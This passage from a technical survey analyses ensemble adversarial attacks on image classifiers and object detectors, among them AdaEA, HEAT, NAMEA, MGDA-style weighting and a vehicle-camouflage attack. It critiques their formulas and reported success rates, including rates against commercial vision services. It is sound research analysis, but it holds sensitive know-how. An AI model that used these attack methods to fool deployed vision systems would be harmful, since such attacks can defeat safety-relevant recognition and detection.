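The derivation assumes that $\beta$ is close to zero, but the tests set it to 50. If this is on the same scale as the perturbation cap of 16/255, a single trial step has a Euclidean length of 50 before clipping, about twice that of the largest allowed perturbation. A Taylor expansion is of little use for steps that large. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off or fell. They attribute the rise to a growing alignment term and the later change to growing approximation error. Another possible explanation is that large steps push many pixel values to the cap on every trial, so the loop behaves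 more like one with sign steps. The pseudocode also goes through the surrogates in a fixed order, although the derivation requires a random one.

### Results on 31 targets

The six surrogates in the main test were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models (a ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S12). The 31 targets were 16 ordinary models, eight adversarially trained ones and seven other defences. The next table gives average published success rates, in percent, for the versions without outer momentum and for ordinary I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on fused logits.

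| Targets | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Flatness step only | Serial step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary | 69.8 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 85.2 |
| 8 adversarially trained | 29.8 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| 7 other defences | 88.6 | 87.2 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 83.5 |
| All 31 | 63.7 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 85.8 | 82.5 |

The serial step produces nearly all the gain, which is by far the largest on adversarially trained targets. Without outer momentum, adding the flatness step lowers the overall average success rate. With momentum, the full attack raises the success rate on XCiT-M12, a larger relative of one surrogate, from 22.8% to 77.8%.

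This result depends on the adversarially trained surrogates. Six of the eight adversarially trained targets are ResNets or XCiT transformers, the same two families as those surrogates. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, the full attack with momentum averaged 37% on those eight targets, against 35% for MI-FGSM. On XCiT-M12 it reached only 21.2%. It also did worse than MI-FGSM on the three ordinary transformers, averaging 53% against 58%. A pool of Inception networks and a ResNet, the standard choice in older papers, gave a similar gain of about two points on the adversarially trained targets.

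Results were equally modest with a mixed pool that contained no adversarially trained models. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two small transformers and two convolutional networks as surrogates and capped perturbations at 8/255. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, the Common Weakness Attack averaged 42.2% success over 17 targets, compared with 42.6% for equal weights. When the base attack also resized and padded the image at random, the Common Weakness Attack raised success from 56.4% to 65.6%.

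Unequal gradient lengths could explain this pattern. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in pixels, so its gradients tend to be short, and four ordinary ResNets can easily outweigh two adversarially trained models in a fused attack. Dividing every gradient by its length gives those two models a third of the influence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that in other attacks, the one surrogate that resembles the target gets "overwhelmed" by the rest. Their object-detection test is consistent with this. A universal patch (one pattern pasted onto every image) computed on the averaged losses of the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 looked much like the patch for YOLOv5 alone. The Common Weakness Attack produced a quite different patch and lowered the average precision of six unseen detectors from 37.4% to 12.4%.

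The published comparisons omit an obvious control, an attack that normalises each surrogate's gradient and averages the results, with all gradients computed at the same image. If this attack matched the serial step, the serial step's gain would come from balancing gradient lengths and not from alignment.

### How much the gradients aligned

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also measured the average cosine between models' gradients. Compared with MI-FGSM, their attack raised it from 0.185 to 0.193 among the surrogates, from 0.024 to 0.032 between surrogates and targets, and from 0.061 to 0.076 among the targets.

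The first pair of figures probably makes the surrogates look more alike than they are. An average over all 36 ordered pairs of six surrogates includes six comparisons of a model with itself, each with a cosine of 1. If the reported averages include these self-comparisons, the average cosine between different surrogates rose from 0.022 to 0.032. This seems likely because the corrected values are very close to the figures for surrogates and targets.

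Alignment rose by between a third and a half in relative terms, but the gradients remained almost perpendicular, at about 88 degrees. Such a small change seems unlikely to account for a gain of nearly 40 points on adversarially trained targets. The positive averages also suggest that the finished images are not at an optimum of the pool's loss, although the second bound assumes they are. At an optimum, the inner products would have to sum to zero or less.

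They also plotted the target models' losses around one finished image from each attack. With the Common Weakness Attack, the curves were flatter and the peaks closer together. This matches the theory, but the comparison was by eye, and neither the plots nor the cosines separate the effect of the serial step from that of the flatness step.

### Projection and the minimum-norm combination

Multi-task learning has a similar problem to ensemble attacks, because a network trained on several tasks gets a different gradient from each. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a simple remedy, PCGrad. It leaves two gradients alone if their inner product is positive. If the product is negative, PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each by projection:

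$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j.$$

The new $g_i$ is perpendicular to $g_j$, so a small step along it no longer lowers the other task's objective. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats this for every pair in random order and sums the results. A later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses.

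The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, does have an objective. It chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \Big\|\sum_k w_k g_k\Big\|^2, \qquad d = \sum_k w_k^* g_k.$$

Since $d$ is the shortest combination, moving from $d$ towards any $g_k$ cannot shorten it, so $\langle d, g_k - d\rangle \ge 0$ and hence $\langle d, g_k\rangle \ge \|d\|^2$. A small step along $d$ therefore raises every surrogate's loss, unless $d$ is zero, in which case no direction can raise them all.

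Both guarantees apply to small steps along the combined gradient, but most transfer attacks take sign steps. For example, an image with two pixel values might have surrogate gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which conflict because their inner product is −9. The table gives the first-order change in the two losses for a step along each combination, then for a sign step of size 1.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Along the gradient | Sign step | After the sign step |
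|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4.5, 1) | +46, −3.5 | (1, 1) | +11, 0 |
| PCGrad | (5.39, 6.59) | +60.5, +1.2 | (1, 1) | +11, 0 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | +1, +1 | (0, 1) | +1, +1 |

Before taking signs, PCGrad slightly improves the attack on the second surrogate, whereas the plain mean weakens it. After taking signs, the two methods produce the same step, which doesn't help against the second surrogate. MGDA's step still helps slightly against both surrogates.

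Even that depends on an exact zero. If the second gradient were $(-1, 1.2)$, MGDA would return about $(0.02, 1.18)$. The sign step would again be $(1, 1)$, and the losses would change by +11 and +0.2. If it were $(-1, 0.8)$, MGDA would return about $(-0.01, 0.82)$, and the sign step $(-1, 1)$ would lower the first loss by 9. Taking the sign turns even a negligible entry into a full-sized step, which can break the guarantee that justified using MGDA.

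A sign step therefore discards any correction to the gradient that flips no sign, and it can exaggerate one that does. Momentum reduces this problem slightly, because a correction that flips no sign now still enters the running sum and may flip one later.

For two surrogates, projection is also less of a change than it sounds. If the cosine is $-c$, PCGrad's sum works out as

$$\Big(1 + c\,\frac{\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|}\Big)g_1 + \Big(1 + c\,\frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_2\|}\Big)g_2,$$

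which is a reweighting that favours the shorter gradient. In the example, the factors are 1.09 and 5.5. If the gradients have equal length, both factors are $1 + c$, so PCGrad points in exactly the same direction as the mean, however severe the conflict. MGDA does too, since the shortest combination of two equally long gradients is their midpoint. And if the cosine is only −0.02, as it might be for two nearly unrelated surrogates, the factors stay at about 1.002 and 1.2 even when one gradient is ten times as long as the other.

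### Multi-task methods on ensembles

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, tested these methods on two pools of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. One pool was diverse (ResNet-18, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet) and the other had four ResNet-18s. The attacks ran for 100 iterations with perturbations capped at 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled all four models in a pool at once. The attacker had full access to those models, so the table measures success on the surrogates, not transfer. CAGrad, the method from the conflict-averse paper, searches for a direction near the mean gradient that most improves the worst-off objective.

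| Method | Diverse pool | Four ResNet-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| PCGrad | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| MGDA | 25.2 | 32.5 |
| CAGrad | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| TA-MOO | 38.0 | 41.0 |

PCGrad made almost no difference in either pool, as one would expect if conflicts are rare or mild, or if the sign steps erase most corrections.

MGDA did worse than equal weights on the diverse pool because the gradients had unequal lengths. When gradients are perpendicular, MGDA's weights are proportional to $1/\|g_k\|^2$, so the shortest gradient gets the most weight. EfficientNet's gradients averaged 0.98 in length, while those of the other three models averaged between 4.3 and 7.4. MGDA gave EfficientNet just over half the total weight. Success on that model rose from 47% to 56%, but success on GoogLeNet fell from 48% to 37%. With four ResNet-18s, the lengths were similar and MGDA beat equal weights.

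TA-MOO, Bui and colleagues' own method, keeps MGDA's objective but penalises weight on models that the image already fools. If the image fools the first $s$ of $m$ models, the penalty is

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{m-s}\Big(1 - \sum_{i=s+1}^{m} w_i\Big)^2.$$

Both terms are zero when all the weight is on surrogates the attack has not yet fooled. The large gain suggests that identifying these surrogates is more useful than identifying conflicting gradients. Min-max weighting, which concentrates on the surrogate with the lowest loss, also did well on the diverse pool, with 35.8%, although it does not account for gradient conflict.

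Little of this gain transferred. In another test, Bui and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-18, MobileNet and EfficientNet. TA-MOO raised the share of images that fooled all three surrogates from 31.7% to 41.0%. They then tested the images on three groups, each made up of one surrogate and two unseen networks, VGG-16 and a WideResNet. The share that fooled every model in a group rose by 0.1, 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and some of that increase may come from the surrogate in each group.

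### Orthogonal gradients and local patches

Some newer attacks rebuild the gradients more thoroughly. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proposes HEAT, which looks for directions that several surrogates are sensitive to and combines the most influential ones into a shared direction. But if the surrogates' gradients are nearly perpendicular, they may have no strong shared direction.

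The vehicle-camouflage attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues takes a different approach, called orthogonal gradient alignment. It splits the surface texture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because two detectors may disagree about a car door and agree about the roof. For each patch it puts the surrogates' gradients into the columns of a matrix $G$, decomposes the table of their inner products as $G^\top G = V\Sigma V^\top$, and multiplies $G$ by

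$$B = \sqrt{\bar\lambda}\;V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top.$$

The new gradients satisfy $(GB)^\top(GB) = \bar\lambda I$, so they are perpendicular to each other and all have length $\sqrt{\bar\lambda}$. The attack then adds them, giving more weight to detectors that are harder to fool.

Despite its name, the method makes gradients perpendicular, which removes agreement as well as conflict. Even two gradients with a cosine of 0.9 come out perpendicular. The method also gives a surrogate whose gradient has almost vanished as much strength as the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the attack from stalling, but it can also amplify noise. For the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ with equal weights, the method returns a multiple of $(0.81, 1.16)$. A step along this gradient would help both surrogates, but its signs are again those of the plain mean. The correction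 is therefore more useful for an attack that keeps the size of each gradient entry than for one that takes sign steps.

Working patch by patch also helps because, instead of one weight per surrogate for the whole image, local weights can favour one model on the door and another on the roof. This gives the correction more chances to flip signs.

### Gradients from attended and unattended regions

Zou and colleagues also divide up the image, but by which regions matter most to each surrogate. Their attack, NAMEA (AAAI 2026), builds on the observation that convolutional networks and transformers often rely on different parts of an image. Covering the regions most important to ResNet-18 with noise lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks by up to 30%, and that of transformers by less than 10%. This gap may also arise because transformers cope better with missing regions in general, which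 the team could have tested by covering random regions of the same size.

NAMEA has the same two-level structure as SMER, with 16 trial steps in each of ten outer iterations, but it works on two trial images side by side. At each trial step, it picks a surrogate and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient on the first trial image and take a sign step.
2. Use Grad-CAM, a method that maps which regions support the correct label, to find the surrogate's attended region.
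3. Fill that region of the second trial image with random noise, compute the gradient on what remains, and take a sign step there.

At the end of the loop, NAMEA combines the two gradients as $g_{tr} + g_{te}\odot\bar{\mathbb{M}}$, where $g_{tr}$ comes from the first trial image and $g_{te}$ from the second. The mask $\bar{\mathbb{M}}$ is 1 outside the surrogate's attended region and 0 inside it, so $g_{te}$ adds information only outside that region, while $g_{tr}$ covers the whole image. Another module strengthens gradients from the middle layers of convolutional networks and weakens small gradient channels in transformers.

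Zou and colleagues report average margins of 15.0 points over AdaEA and 9.6 over SMER. The next table shows their success rates in percent, averaged over nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. DI-MI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding.

| Base attack | Equal weights | AdaEA | SMER | NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 23.7 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 48.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.6 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 60.8 |
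| DI-MI-FGSM | 56.4 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 80.4 |

The two headline margins match the MI-FGSM results, but the margin over AdaEA appears to contain an error. Zou and colleagues report that AdaEA averages 47.6% on the convolutional targets, but its eight individual scores average 50.9%. The margin is 13.4 points when calculated from the individual scores, as in the table.

NAMEA's lead over SMER shrank from 13.2 points with I-FGSM to 5.3 with DI-MI-FGSM, mainly because there was less room to improve. With each base attack, NAMEA failed about a fifth less often than SMER. Its lead was smaller on commercial image-recognition services. With DI-MI-FGSM, it fooled Google's service on 55 of 100 images (52 for SMER), Alibaba's on 53 (48) and Baidu's on 64 (61). Differences this small could easily be chance.

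The ablation supports the use of both gradients. Removing the gradient from the unattended regions lowered average success by 9.2 points, removing the other gradient lowered it by 7.4, and removing the extra module lowered it by about two. The second trial image doubles the number of gradient evaluations in the loop, so NAMEA might have gained just from using more versions of the image. Zou and colleagues checked this by replacing the masked image with a randomly transformed one, keeping the number of copies the same. The masked version did better. It also did better than masking everything except the attended region or using random patches.

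These controls make it fairly likely that the unattended regions contribute something of their own. It is less clear whether they do so by reducing gradient conflict. NAMEA adds its two gradients without checking their inner product, and Zou and colleagues do not measure whether the surrogates' gradients conflict less as a result. Greater variety in the gradients would explain the gain equally well.

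## Setting model weights from the surrogates alone

An attack can also leave its surrogates' gradients unchanged and adjust the weight of each one. Some attacks tune the weights by querying the target, but others calculate them from the surrogates alone.

### What a weight can change

Weights can correct for unequal gradient lengths, favour the surrogate that is hardest to fool, or favour the one for which a step along its gradient most raises the other surrogates' losses. These aims can conflict. An adversarially trained surrogate tends to have short gradients and to resist attack, which are both reasons to raise its weight. But if a step along its gradient barely changes the other surrogates' losses, a rule based on the third aim will lower its weight. SMER's reweighing instead tends to favour surrogates that the image already fools.

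When each step uses just the sign of the weighted gradient sum, the weights matter only where the surrogates' gradients differ in sign. Two unrelated gradients agree in sign at half of all pixel values, and four agree at one in eight, so the weights can change the step at more pixel values when there are more surrogates.

### Favouring the hardest surrogate

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, give the most weight to surrogates that still resist. Let $F_k(\delta)$ be the margin by which surrogate $k$ prefers the correct label under perturbation $\delta$. The attack solves

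$$\min_\delta \max_w \Big[\sum_k w_k F_k(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\|^2\Big],$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Without the second term, the maximum would put all the weight on the surrogate with the largest margin, and the attack could jump from one surrogate to another as the margins change. The second term pulls the weights towards $1/K$, and a very large $\gamma$ makes them equal.

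Suppose the margins of four surrogates are 5, 3, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 4$, the maximising weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. With $\gamma = 8$, they are about 0.56, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.06. The attack moves towards such values gradually, taking one gradient step on the perturbation and then one on the weights:

$$w \leftarrow \Pi\big[w + \lambda\big(F(\delta) - \gamma(w - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1})\big)\big].$$

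Here $\Pi$ returns the nearest valid set of weights. With equal starting weights and $\lambda = 0.02$, one update gives 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22.

The tests used small classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. The next table shows the percentage of images that fooled all four surrogates.

| Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Equal, with clipped losses | 71.5 | 77.8 |
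| Set by hand to favour robust models | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| Average final min-max weights, held fixed | 77.8 | 81.0 |
| Min-max, updated at every step | 90.2 | 84.4 |

On MNIST, the equal-weight attack almost always fooled two of the surrogates, but the other two still classified 41% and 35% of images correctly. Min-max weighting lowered those accuracies to 7% and 6%, while raising the accuracy of the first two by only about one percentage point on average. Updating the weights during the attack helps because the right weights change as it proceeds. One surrogate's weight rose to 0.45 while it was hard to fool and then fell to 0.3.

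None of these tests used a held-out target, so they measure success on the surrogates, not transfer. There is some reason to expect transfer. If the target's margin were always a weighted average of the surrogates' margins, it could never exceed the largest of them, so reducing the largest would limit the target's margin too. But the target's margin may not behave like such an average, and the hardest surrogate may not resemble any likely target.

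The CIFAR-10 results show how this could happen. Reweighting helped the attack most against a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions and classified only 55% of clean images correctly. The min-max paper's appendix reports a second pool that combined the same perceptron with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. Min-max weighting cut the perceptron's accuracy under attack from 25.8% to 13.5%, while the accuracy of the other three networks rose by one or two points each. An attacker targeting a modern network like these would probably not want that trade-off. Bui and colleagues' TA-MOO, which follows a similar rule, also gained little on groups that included unseen networks.

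### AdaEA's trial steps

AdaEA instead favours the surrogate whose gradient carries over best. At each iteration, Chen and colleagues compute every surrogate's gradient $g_i$ at the current image and make one trial image per surrogate by taking a sign step along it. They then run every trial image through every surrogate. The loss of surrogate $k$ on the trial image made with surrogate $i$'s gradient is

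$$s_{k,i} = J_k\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i),\, y\big).$$

Dividing by $s_{k,k}$, the loss that surrogate $k$'s own gradient achieves, shows how good a substitute $g_i$ is for $g_k$. AdaEA averages this ratio over the other surrogates, multiplies it by a scale $\beta$ and applies a softmax:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}.$$

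The attack discards the trial images, fuses the surrogates' logits with the new weights and takes its real step along the resulting gradient. With four surrogates, the trials add 16 forward passes per iteration.

If the mean ratios are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, then with $\beta = 10$, the value Chen and colleagues use, the softmax inputs are 5, 6, 4 and 5.

| Surrogate | Mean ratio | $\rho$ | $e^\rho$ | Weight |
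|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 148 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 6 | 403 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.4 | 4 | 55 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.5 | 5 | 148 | 0.20 |

A difference of 0.1 in the mean ratio multiplies the weight by $e$, or about 2.7. With $\beta = 1$, all the weights would lie between 0.23 and 0.28, and with $\beta = 50$, surrogate B would get a weight of 0.99.

If the four gradients are unrelated and equally long, switching from equal weights to these flips about 19% of the combined gradient's signs. The combined gradient then has a cosine of 0.88 with B's gradient and 0.12 with C's, compared with 0.5 for each under equal weights. So AdaEA can come close to attacking a single surrogate, and the other surrogates help determine which one.

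### What the loss ratio measures

The ratio compares total losses rather than the increases from the trial steps, so it also depends on how far the attack has progressed. Suppose a surrogate's current loss is 0.1, and its own gradient would add 0.9, A's 0.2 and B's 0.1. The ratios are then 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. If this were the only surrogate in the average, A would get 2.7 times B's weight. If the current loss were 8 later in the attack, the same increases would give ratios of 0.92 and 0.91, and A would get only 1.1 times B's weight. AdaEA's weights therefore tend to become more equal again as the image fools more of the surrogates.

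The formula can also give a robust surrogate too little weight. Suppose A and B are ordinary surrogates, and C is adversarially trained and has a loss that hardly changes whichever gradient the attack follows. The ratios measured on C are then close to 1, say 0.95 for both A and B. Suppose also that every ratio measured on A or B is 0.5, so all three gradients transfer equally well to ordinary networks. The mean ratio is 0.725 for A and for B but only 0.5 for C, because each surrogate's mean excludes the ratio measured on itself. The resulting weights are 0.475 each for A and B and 0.05 for C, although C's gradient is as useful as the others. Min-max weighting would probably give C the most weight.

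Averaging over the pool also favours the majority architecture. If three similar convolutional networks substitute well for one another, each gets two good ratios from the other two, while a lone transformer gets none. The trials draw their validation models from the same pool, so they provide little information about kinds of model that the pool lacks.

### The disparity filter

AdaEA's other component is a filter that compares the surrogates' gradients at each pixel. Chen and colleagues compute the cosine between the three-value colour gradients of every pair of surrogates and average the results. If the average is −0.3 or lower, the filter sets the combined gradient at that pixel to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel keeps its current value for that step, unless the base attack uses momentum, in which case earlier gradients can still change it.

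This could help where the surrogates' gradients nearly cancel, because a sign step would turn the small residue into a full-sized change.

The number of surrogates strongly affects how often the filter acts. With four surrogates, the threshold lies just above −1/3, the lowest possible average. The next table gives the expected share of frozen pixels in two simple cases. In the first, the surrogates' three-value vectors are unrelated. In the second, each surrogate pushes all three channels equally, towards lighter or darker at random.

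| Surrogates | Unrelated directions | Lighter or darker only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 75% |
| 4 | 3% | 38% |

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold with a pool of two surrogates and then used it with four. Real gradients probably fall between the two cases, and counting the frozen pixels would show where. The rule itself is also in some doubt, because the text describes an average over all surrogates, as in the table, but the printed formula compares one surrogate's average with the threshold.

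### AdaEA's results and ablation

In the main test, the surrogates were ResNet-18, Inception v3 and two small transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T. The attack used I-FGSM for 20 iterations, with a step of 2/255 and a perturbation cap of 8/255. The table gives mean success rates in percent over four convolutional and four transformer targets. The rate before each arrow is for equal weights, and the rate after it is for AdaEA.

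| Data set | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2 → 40.5 | 23.9 → 49.7 | 26.6 → 45.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.4 → 66.5 | 64.1 → 75.7 | 63.8 → 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 54.0 → 55.0 | 38.7 → 43.7 | 46.4 → 49.4 |

AdaEA's gain over the equal-weight ensemble shrinks from 18.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 on ImageNet. The equal-weight ensemble still failed on more than half of the ImageNet attempts, so there was room for a larger gain. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, also on ImageNet, AdaEA's advantage on models outside the surrogate pool was under half a point.

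The ImageNet gain was also larger on targets that more closely resembled the surrogates. Success rose by about 6.4 points on ViT-B and DeiT-B, which are larger versions of two of the surrogates, by 3.5 on two Swin transformers, and by 1.0 on the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, no combination of base attack and ensemble method fooled any of three adversarially trained targets on more than 2.5% of images.

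AdaEA's lead over SVRE in these tests is hard to trust. Chen and colleagues report that SVRE lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 37.1% to 23.0%, although it helped in most other tests. They also say they used four inner updates, which would be a quarter of SVRE's default for a pool of this size.

The ablation, on CIFAR-10 with a slightly different set of targets, separates the weights from the filter.

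| Version | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30.0 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Adaptive weights only | 39.5 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Filter only | 38.3 | 47.6 | 42.4 |
| Both | 40.9 | 49.7 | 44.8 |

The filter alone helps more than the weights alone, and their effects largely overlap. Adding the weights to the filter gains only 2.4 points, so an attacker could skip the trial steps and keep most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues did not publish an ablation on ImageNet. If the same proportions held there, adding the weights to the filter would gain less than half a point.

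Chen and colleagues also tuned both settings by looking at success on unseen models, which makes AdaEA slightly less independent of the targets than its formula suggests. In the tuning, with ResNet-18 and ViT-T as surrogates, a larger $\beta$ raised success on transformers and lowered it on convolutional networks, which they attribute to a stronger focus on ViT-T. If they are right, ViT-T must have had the higher ratio, meaning that its gradient substituted better for ResNet-18's than the reverse. Yet giving ViT-T more weight made the attack worse on other convolutional networks, so carry-over to one convolutional surrogate was evidently a poor guide to carry-over to the rest of that family.

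### HEAT's shared direction

HEAT, which Ma, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, combines trial steps with a search for a common direction. It stacks the surrogates' gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ and computes the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in pixel space, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the gradients, taken together, extend along each one. HEAT keeps the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up 70% of the total and adds them up:

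$$V_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i v_i.$$

If the surrogates share a strong direction, $v_1$ will be close to it. If the gradients are perpendicular, as they nearly are in most measurements on ImageNet, each $v_i$ is one surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and $\sigma_i$ is that gradient's original length. Four perpendicular gradients of equal length have four equal singular values, so three are needed to reach the 70% threshold. The supposedly shared direction is then a sum of three directions and can leave out one surrogate entirely.

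The sign of $v_i$ is also arbitrary, because a singular value decomposition remains valid if $v_i$ and the matching column of $U$ both change sign. The formula could just as well return a direction that lowers the losses. The published algorithm has no step to choose the sign, such as requiring a positive inner product with the mean gradient. HEAT uses $V_k$ only to make a trial image, then computes its final gradient there. Some of its gain could therefore come from measuring gradients away from the current image, as in SVRE, whether or not the direction is shared.

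### HEAT's two kinds of weights

HEAT multiplies each surrogate's gradient by two weights. The intra-domain weight resembles AdaEA's ratio but takes the logarithm of the loss on the other surrogate:

$$w_i^{\text{intra}} \propto \sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\log s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}.$$

Early in an attack, while the surrogates still classify the image correctly, losses are commonly below 1, so their logarithms are negative. HEAT then divides each raw weight by the sum of the raw weights. If two surrogates have raw weights of −1 and −2, the normalised weights are 0.33 and 0.67, so the surrogate with the worse carry-over gets twice the weight.

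Each surrogate's inter-domain weight starts from its loss on the shared trial image and its alignment factor, which is the reciprocal of its average gradient cosine with the other surrogates. Ma and colleagues write that better-aligned models get a larger factor, but a reciprocal gives them a smaller one. The factor is also unstable when the average cosine is near zero, since 0.02 gives 50 and −0.02 gives −50.

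HEAT converts each number into the surrogate's share of the pool's total, sums $-s\log s$ over the two shares and weights the surrogate by the reciprocal of this "entropy". This is meant to give more weight to surrogates that contribute a lot, but the surrogate that contributes least can get a larger weight than one that contributes far more, because $-s\log s$ is small for very low shares as well as very high ones. With HEAT's temperature parameter, which rescales the shares, set to 1, $-s\log s$ is 0.25 for a share of 0.7 and 0.23 for a share of 0.1.

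HEAT does well in its own tests, so its code may differ from the published formulas. With AdaEA's four surrogates, it raised success on eight unseen CIFAR-10 models from 13.0% to 40.3%. The shared direction alone reached 31.7%, adding the intra-domain weights raised this to 36.7%, and adding the inter-domain weights raised it to 40.3%. On ImageNet, HEAT reached 44.1%, against 38.3% for AdaEA and 18.4% for equal weights. The baselines in these tests are far below those in Chen and colleagues' main test. They look more like results for a single-step attack, for which Chen and colleagues measured 12.8% with equal weights on CIFAR-10.

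Ma and colleagues specify which base attack they used in another CIFAR-10 test. The table gives mean success rates in percent. Its last column adds the AdaEA results that Chen and colleagues reported in their own paper for the same surrogates and target architectures. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image.

| Base attack | Equal weights | SVRE | AdaEA | HEAT | AdaEA, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
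| I-FGSM | 16.9 | 30.1 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 44.6 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
| DI-FGSM | 49.5 | 54.4 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 80.3 |

HEAT beats AdaEA with each base attack when Ma and colleagues run both, but the AdaEA results Chen and colleagues originally reported are higher than HEAT's in two of the three rows. Chen and colleagues used 20 iterations with a step size of 2/255, while Ma and colleagues used ten with a step size of 0.8/255. These settings appear to matter about as much as the ensemble method. Ma and colleagues' I-FGSM figures for SVRE match Chen and colleagues' to two decimal places on all eight targets despite the different settings, so they probably come from the earlier paper rather than a new run.

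### Pools with a missing family

Both research groups also varied the surrogate pool, which roughly tests whether transfer among surrogates predicts transfer to unseen targets. The next table shows mean success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 models, with equal weights before each arrow and the adaptive method after it.

| Method and surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEA, 3 convolutional | 50.9 → 56.8 | 10.8 → 13.6 |
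| AdaEA, 3 transformers | 36.7 → 36.5 | 69.8 → 72.7 |
| AdaEA, 2 of each | 31.6 → 42.9 | 24.4 → 51.0 |
| HEAT, 3 convolutional | 22.3 → 28.1 | 6.5 → 10.2 |
| HEAT, 3 transformers | 34.9 → 35.4 | 47.4 → 57.1 |
| HEAT, 2 of each | 17.4 → 35.8 | 10.0 → 47.0 |

With only transformer surrogates, neither method helped much on convolutional targets. With only convolutional surrogates, both gained more points on convolutional targets than on transformers, although the gains on transformers were larger relative to their low starting rates. The gains on both kinds of target were largest with mixed pools. Carry-over within a pool therefore seems to be informative about targets from the model families in that pool, and much less informative about other targets. The evidence is indirect because AdaEA's filter and HEAT's shared direction also contribute to these gains.

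Researchers could test directly whether the ratio predicts transfer. For each surrogate, they could record its average ratio during the ensemble attack, run an ordinary attack on that surrogate alone and measure success on held-out targets. If the ratio predicts transfer, the single-model attacks on surrogates with high ratios should succeed most often. Together, the single-model attacks need no more gradient evaluations than one equal-weight attack on the same pool. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

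### Soft weights inside one surrogate

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, August 2026) proposes BMAT, which also adjusts "soft weights", though here the term means the parameters of the surrogate network itself. BMAT normally uses one surrogate to compute the perturbation and another as a stand-in for the target, and it alternates between two levels of optimization.

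At the inner level, BMAT updates the perturbation $\phi$ and the surrogate's parameters $\omega$ together:

$$\min_\phi \max_\omega \; \big[-J_\omega(x+\phi, y) - \tau J_\omega(x, y)\big].$$

BMAT updates the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss, and updates the surrogate's parameters to lower that loss on both the perturbed and clean images. One backward pass supplies the gradients for both updates, and BMAT restores the original parameters before each new round. This is a brief form of adversarial training during the attack, and it makes the single surrogate harder to fool. Min-max weighting instead gives more weight to the hardest model in a pool.

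The outer level improves the starting perturbation. BMAT estimates how changing the start would change the stand-in's loss at the end of the inner updates, using an implicit gradient that avoids backpropagating through every update. After a few rounds, it runs an ordinary attack from the learned start. BMAT's outer level maximises transfer to the stand-in, whereas AdaEA uses transfer to other surrogates only to set the weights.

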